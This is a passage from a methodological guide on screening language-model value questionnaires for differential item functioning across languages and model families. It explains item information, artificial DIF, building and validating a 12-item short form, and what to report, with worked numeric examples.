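Non-uniform DIF is harder to repair by splitting items. *A comparison of the polytomous Rasch analysis output of RUMM2030 and R* recommends splitting items with uniform DIF and removing those with non-uniform DIF. In a Rasch model, all items discriminate equally, so a split item can't have a different slope for each group. A two-parameter model allows separate slopes, but a few dozen language models seldom provide enough data to estimate them.

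### Re-estimating after each change

Faulty items distort the matching score, which can make sound items look faulty. Health researchers call this artificial DIF. *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research* therefore recommends dealing with flagged items one at a time, starting with the largest effect.

Suppose three of ten equally discriminating authority items are 1.5 logits too easy to endorse in Chinese. If the analyst matches models on the average of all ten, the faulty items appear at +1.05 and the seven sound ones at −0.45. Both values exceed 0.43 in size, the lower limit for moderate DIF on the ETS scale, so all ten items look biased, and dropping every flagged item at once would leave no authority items. Removing just one faulty item moves the sound ones to −0.33, and removing the other two brings them to zero.

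*A Rasch analysis of the Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT)* initially found DIF by gender, age and country, but further analysis attributed all of it to artificial DIF.

### Item information

Item information measures how much an answer narrows down a model's trait level. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of endorsement at that trait level. Information is highest at P = 0.5, where it equals a²/4. It adds up across items, and the standard error of the trait estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

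Suppose an item has a discrimination, or slope, of 2.0 when the analyst pools English and Chinese answers. At P = 0.5 its information is the squared slope times 0.25, which is 4 × 0.25 = 1.00. If most of that slope comes from a gap between the languages and the slope within each language is only 0.8, the item's real contribution is 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16. Squaring the slope magnifies the false discrimination described at the start.

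An analyst who selects items before screening them will therefore favour such items. Suppose a 12-item scale has six of them and six sound items with a discrimination of 1.2, each of which contributes 0.36 to the total information. The apparent total is 8.16, which gives a standard error of 0.35, but the real total is 3.12, which gives 0.57. Twelve sound items would have given a standard error of 0.48, so the mixed scale is less precise than the sound one, even though it appeared more precise.

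An item's information also depends on the model's trait level, θ. An item with a = 1.5 and b = 2 contributes 0.56 for a model at θ = 2 but only 0.10 for one at θ = 0. Dhar and colleagues selected the most informative half of 250 mathematics items for models one unit below average and again for models one unit above. The two halves shared about 47 of their 125 items, fewer than the 62 or 63 expected by chance. The analyst therefore has to decide which range of the trait the short form should cover.

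Items could instead be chosen separately for each model, but a fixed short form is easier to check. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* estimates a model's ability after every answer and picks the item with the most information at that level. With fifty times fewer items, it gave more valid and less variable results on MMLU than random selection. On a value questionnaire, however, this method would keep choosing items with falsely high slopes, and two model families could end up answering items with different biases. *Adjusting for cross-cultural differences in computer-adaptive tests of quality of life* also notes uncertainty about how DIF affects item selection in adaptive tests.

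### Short forms of translated benchmarks

Dhar and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on short forms for language models across languages. They tested 102 models on 250 school mathematics questions in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 general knowledge questions in seven languages. All the models were open and instruction-tuned, with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

Their DIF test, described earlier, flagged an average of 48.3% of the non-anchor items in mathematics and 31.8% in general knowledge. Swahili, at 69%, raises the general knowledge average considerably. The other five languages ranged from 21% to 27% and averaged 24%.

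In general knowledge, as in mathematics, item locations were more stable across languages than discriminations. Across the six subjects, Kendall's W was between 0.42 and 0.64 for location and between 0.13 and 0.32 for discrimination. Seven unrelated rankings would give about 0.14, so in at least one subject the discrimination rankings agreed no better than chance. Noise explains only part of this low agreement. In mathematics, discrimination rankings correlated at 0.61 between two halves of the model pool in the same language, but at only 0.10 between languages.

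A stable ranking of item locations does not rule out DIF. Rankings agreed better in science and medicine than in other subjects, yet the science and mathematics section of the general knowledge test had the highest rate of DIF, at 45%. Humanities had the lowest, at 24%.

The researchers then kept the most informative half of the items and checked whether it ranked the language models in the same order as the full benchmark. They estimated the item parameters on 80% of the language models and ranked the other 20% (about 20 models). The one-parameter model gives all items the same discrimination, and the three-parameter model adds a parameter for guessing. The table shows median rank correlations. For the last two columns, the researchers chose the items in one language and compared the resulting rankings with those from the full benchmark in another.

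| Basis for choosing items | Mathematics, same language | Knowledge, same language | Mathematics, other language | Knowledge, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter location | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.877 |
| Two-parameter location | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.960 | 0.795 |
| Two-parameter location and discrimination | 0.953 | 0.831 | 0.962 | 0.777 |
| All three parameters | 0.951 | 0.691 | 0.959 | 0.729 |
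| Mean accuracy | Not reported | Not reported | 0.954 | 0.879 |
| Random half | About 0.96 | About 0.70 | Not reported | Not reported |

In mathematics, a random half of the items did about as well as the other selections. In general knowledge, the simplest model did best. Discrimination did less harm across languages than within one. Across languages, it added only 0.018 to the loss, most of which came from switching to the two-parameter model's locations.

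Selecting items by mean accuracy worked about as well as selecting them with the one-parameter model. This is expected because both methods rank the items in the same order when every language model answers every item.

The general knowledge results are weaker evidence than they look. Each half is part of the total, so even two unrelated halves with the same spread would each correlate with it at √½, or 0.71. The random halves reached about 0.70, so they may have been almost uncorrelated with each other. The median of 1.000 could arise if nearly all models gave the same result on about half of the items, because leaving those items out would barely change the ranking.

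The short forms also shifted the scores. The half of the items chosen with the one-parameter model underestimated accuracy on the full general knowledge benchmark by 6.5 percentage points on average, while the half chosen by location and discrimination overestimated it by 8 points. A model's score on a short form therefore can't be compared directly with another model's score on the full questionnaire.

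Dhar and colleagues recommend screening items for DIF before reusing a subset across languages, but they did not build a short form without the flagged items, so their results do not show how much screening would help.

### What may carry over to value items

Discrimination is probably unstable for value items too, since a small change in wording can make any item more or less clear. Analysts would do well to choose items mainly by location and use discrimination only to exclude those with very flat slopes. The advice to test a short form in each new language also applies.

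The rates of DIF found in mathematics tests should not be carried over to value scales. A mathematics problem has the same answer in Swahili and English, so a gap between the languages that remains after adjusting for overall ability suggests a problem with the item or its translation. On a value item, the same gap may reflect a real difference in values on a topic narrower than the whole scale. Value scales also have far fewer items to spare than a 250-item test, since removing half of a ten-item authority scale leaves only five.

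Selecting items by mean accuracy has worked well, but applying the method to value items needs particular care. The equivalent rule is to select items with an endorsement rate near 50%. If one model family endorses an item 20% of the time and another endorses it 80% of the time, the item also averages 50%, so this rule would select it as readily as a sound item. Items selected this way still need to be screened for differential item functioning.

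The full benchmark is also a poor standard for a value questionnaire. If the full version favours one language, a short form that reproduces its rankings perfectly will reproduce that bias.

### Biases that cancel in the full questionnaire

DIF in one item can offset DIF in another. Suppose that, among matched models, family B endorses one item 15 percentage points more often than family A and another 14 points less often. Together, these differences add only 0.01 to B's total score. If a four-item short form keeps the first item but drops the second, the gap in total score grows to 0.15, which raises B's average endorsement rate by almost four percentage points.

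This is likely to happen even when the analyst selects items at random. Suppose the gaps of 20 items cancel exactly and have a standard deviation of 0.10. The average gap of four randomly selected items would typically be about 0.045 in either direction.

Selecting by pooled discrimination is worse, because it tends to keep items biased in the same direction. Suppose family B is two units higher on the trait than family A, and every item has a slope of 1 within each family. An item that is 0.8 logits too easy for B has a slope of about 1.4 between the two families' averages, while one that is 0.8 logits too hard for B has a slope of about 0.6. The first appears to carry more than five times as much information at P = 0.5, so the analyst keeps the item that exaggerates B's lead and drops the one that would offset that bias.

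On real questionnaires, a few items can account for much of the difference. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that five of the 18 economic statements in the Political Compass produced 57% of the total movement between English and Spanish, ignoring direction, compared with 28% if all had contributed equally. Five of the 43 social statements produced 38%, compared with 12%. The language shift in a short form would depend heavily on how many of those statements it kept. The researchers' review of the translations had flagged only some of them, so careful reading alone would not have found them all.

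*A comparison of the polytomous Rasch analysis output of RUMM2030 and R* suggests grouping the items with DIF and testing them together to see whether their biases cancel. If they cancel, the full questionnaire can still give fair totals for that comparison. But the biases may not cancel between two other languages or at another trait level, so the analyst has to repeat the check for the short form.

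### From 60 items to 12

Suppose a questionnaire has 20 items each on authority, fairness and loyalty. Each value covers two topics, such as parents and the state for authority, and each topic has five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items. This makes 12 cells of five items. The short form takes one item from each cell, so every value has four items, two for each topic and two in each keying direction.

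Screening flags 14 of the 60 items. The analyst keeps three because they show no effect in new models, and five because they differ due to a topic in the blueprint. Rewording fixes another three, and the analyst drops the last three, leaving 57. The table shows the five original items for one cell, forward-keyed statements about parental authority. Item 1 is one of the three that the analyst drops.

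| Item | Pooled slope | Slope within languages | Endorsement at θ = 0 | Information, pooled slope | Information, slope within languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 45% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 55% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 12% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Without screening, item 1 would easily have ranked first. Item 2 now has the most information, but its lead over item 3 is not reliable. With 40 models, the standard error of a slope near 1.2 is about 0.45, even if the analyst knows every model's trait level exactly. If item 3 is easier to translate, it is the better choice. Item 4 would be useful if the rest of the form had too few items for models that strongly favour authority.

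The analyst then adds up the group gaps of the 12 chosen items, separately for each value. If the four authority items all lean towards the same language, replacing one with the next-best item in its cell may restore the balance. The analyst should allow only a few such replacements, because trying many combinations until the gap disappears would fit the form to chance differences in this panel.

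If some cells lose more items than others, weights can restore the original balance. Zheng and Yang give each selected item a weight of n/k, where n is the number of items originally in its cell and k is the number kept. If one item is kept from a cell of ten, it gets a weight of 10, and if two are kept from a cell of five, each gets 2.5. Large weights magnify any bias in the few items that remain.

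A four-item scale is imprecise. With an average information of 0.35 per item, its standard error is 0.85, compared with 0.41 for 20 items that average 0.30. Two models would have to differ by about 2.3 standard deviations on authority before the short form could distinguish them at the 5% level. Answers on a five-point scale and repeated runs would help somewhat, but a researcher who needs to compare individual models on three values needs more than 12 items. Alternatively, all 12 items could measure a single value, with a standard error of about 0.49.

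### Contested topics

Dropping every flagged item can change what the questionnaire measures. Suppose 12 of the 60 items concern contested topics such as religion and sexuality. Screening flags six of these and five of the other 48. If the analyst drops all 11, contested items fall from 20% of the pool to 12%. Without quotas, a 12-item form would then contain one or two contested items on average.

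Selecting items by information can remove more of them. If an average model endorses an item only 5% of the time, the item contributes little to a comparison of average models, even if its slope is 1.5. Many items about discrimination are probably like this, because models nearly always give the same answer. Researchers who want to describe models' values as well as rank the models can report a few such items separately.

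The model families already agree on the remaining items, so the short form will make models look more alike than they are. A developer could cite the results as evidence that its models are neutral.

Flags can also disappear when the analyst matches models more carefully. If Stewart and colleagues had dropped all 13 items they first flagged between OpenAI and Anthropic models, they might have lost up to 12 sound ones. The abilities behind the three types of request had correlations of 0.45 to 0.79, which is another reason to set quotas for each type.

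If no sound item remains in a cell, the analyst should write new ones instead of using items from another topic. When most items for a value have DIF between two groups, the analyst should not compare those groups' scores on that value.

### Testing the short form

The analyst first fixes the wording, scoring and item parameters, as when confirming a flag. The new models should include later releases from families already studied and at least one family not yet studied. The test should also use a language that played no part in selecting items, with independent translations.

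The analyst should compare the 12-item short form with the 48 items it leaves out, excluding any that have been dropped or still need repair. Comparing it with all 60 would inflate the agreement because the full score includes the short form's own items. Even if those 12 items were unrelated to the other 48, their total would correlate at about √(12/60), or 0.45, with the full score.

The analyst can also compare the chosen 12 items with random short forms that have the same number of items in each cell, a comparison Zheng and Yang used. If the chosen items agree with the remaining items no better than most random sets do, the selection has added little. The analyst should also check that the chosen items have smaller DIF in the new models than the random sets do. If they don't, the low DIF in the first panel was probably due to chance.

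Few new models will be available at first. With 20 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 0.92. Results from a single new language are even harder to generalise, as the difference between Swahili and Spanish in the general knowledge benchmark illustrates. If the short form fails and the analyst changes it, the revised version needs to be tested on another set of new models.

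### What to report

Other researchers can judge a short form only if they can see what the analyst removed. The published results should include the following.

| Item to report | Details |
|---|---|
| Flagged items | Every item tested, its wording in each language, and its DIF estimate and interval for each comparison |
| Anchors | Which items they were, how the analyst chose them, and whether another rule gives the same result |
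| Changes and removals | The old and new wording, the likely cause of the DIF and the evidence for it |
| Refusal rates | Separate rates by item, family, language and framing, for both the full and short versions |
| Scores | Results for the same models on the full questionnaire, the screened pool and the short form |
| Tests on new data | The models, languages and families used, including any test that failed |

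The estimates matter more than labels such as "moderate" or "large", because readers need the estimates to apply newer cut-offs, like those from Cichrová and colleagues. The list should also include items with inconclusive test results, because testing them on another panel may give a clear result.

Comparing scores before and after each step shows which step changed a difference between groups. Suppose family B leads family A on authority by 0.30 on the full questionnaire, 0.12 on the screened pool and 0.15 on the short form. Screening removed more than half of the lead. If the removed items contained a mistranslated word, 0.12 is more credible. If they were about parents, removing them changed the definition of authority, and 0.30 may be the better answer to the original question.

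Refusal rates can reveal the same problem. If family B refused 12% of the items in the full questionnaire but only 3% of those in the short form, item selection may have removed the topics that B's developer trained it to avoid.
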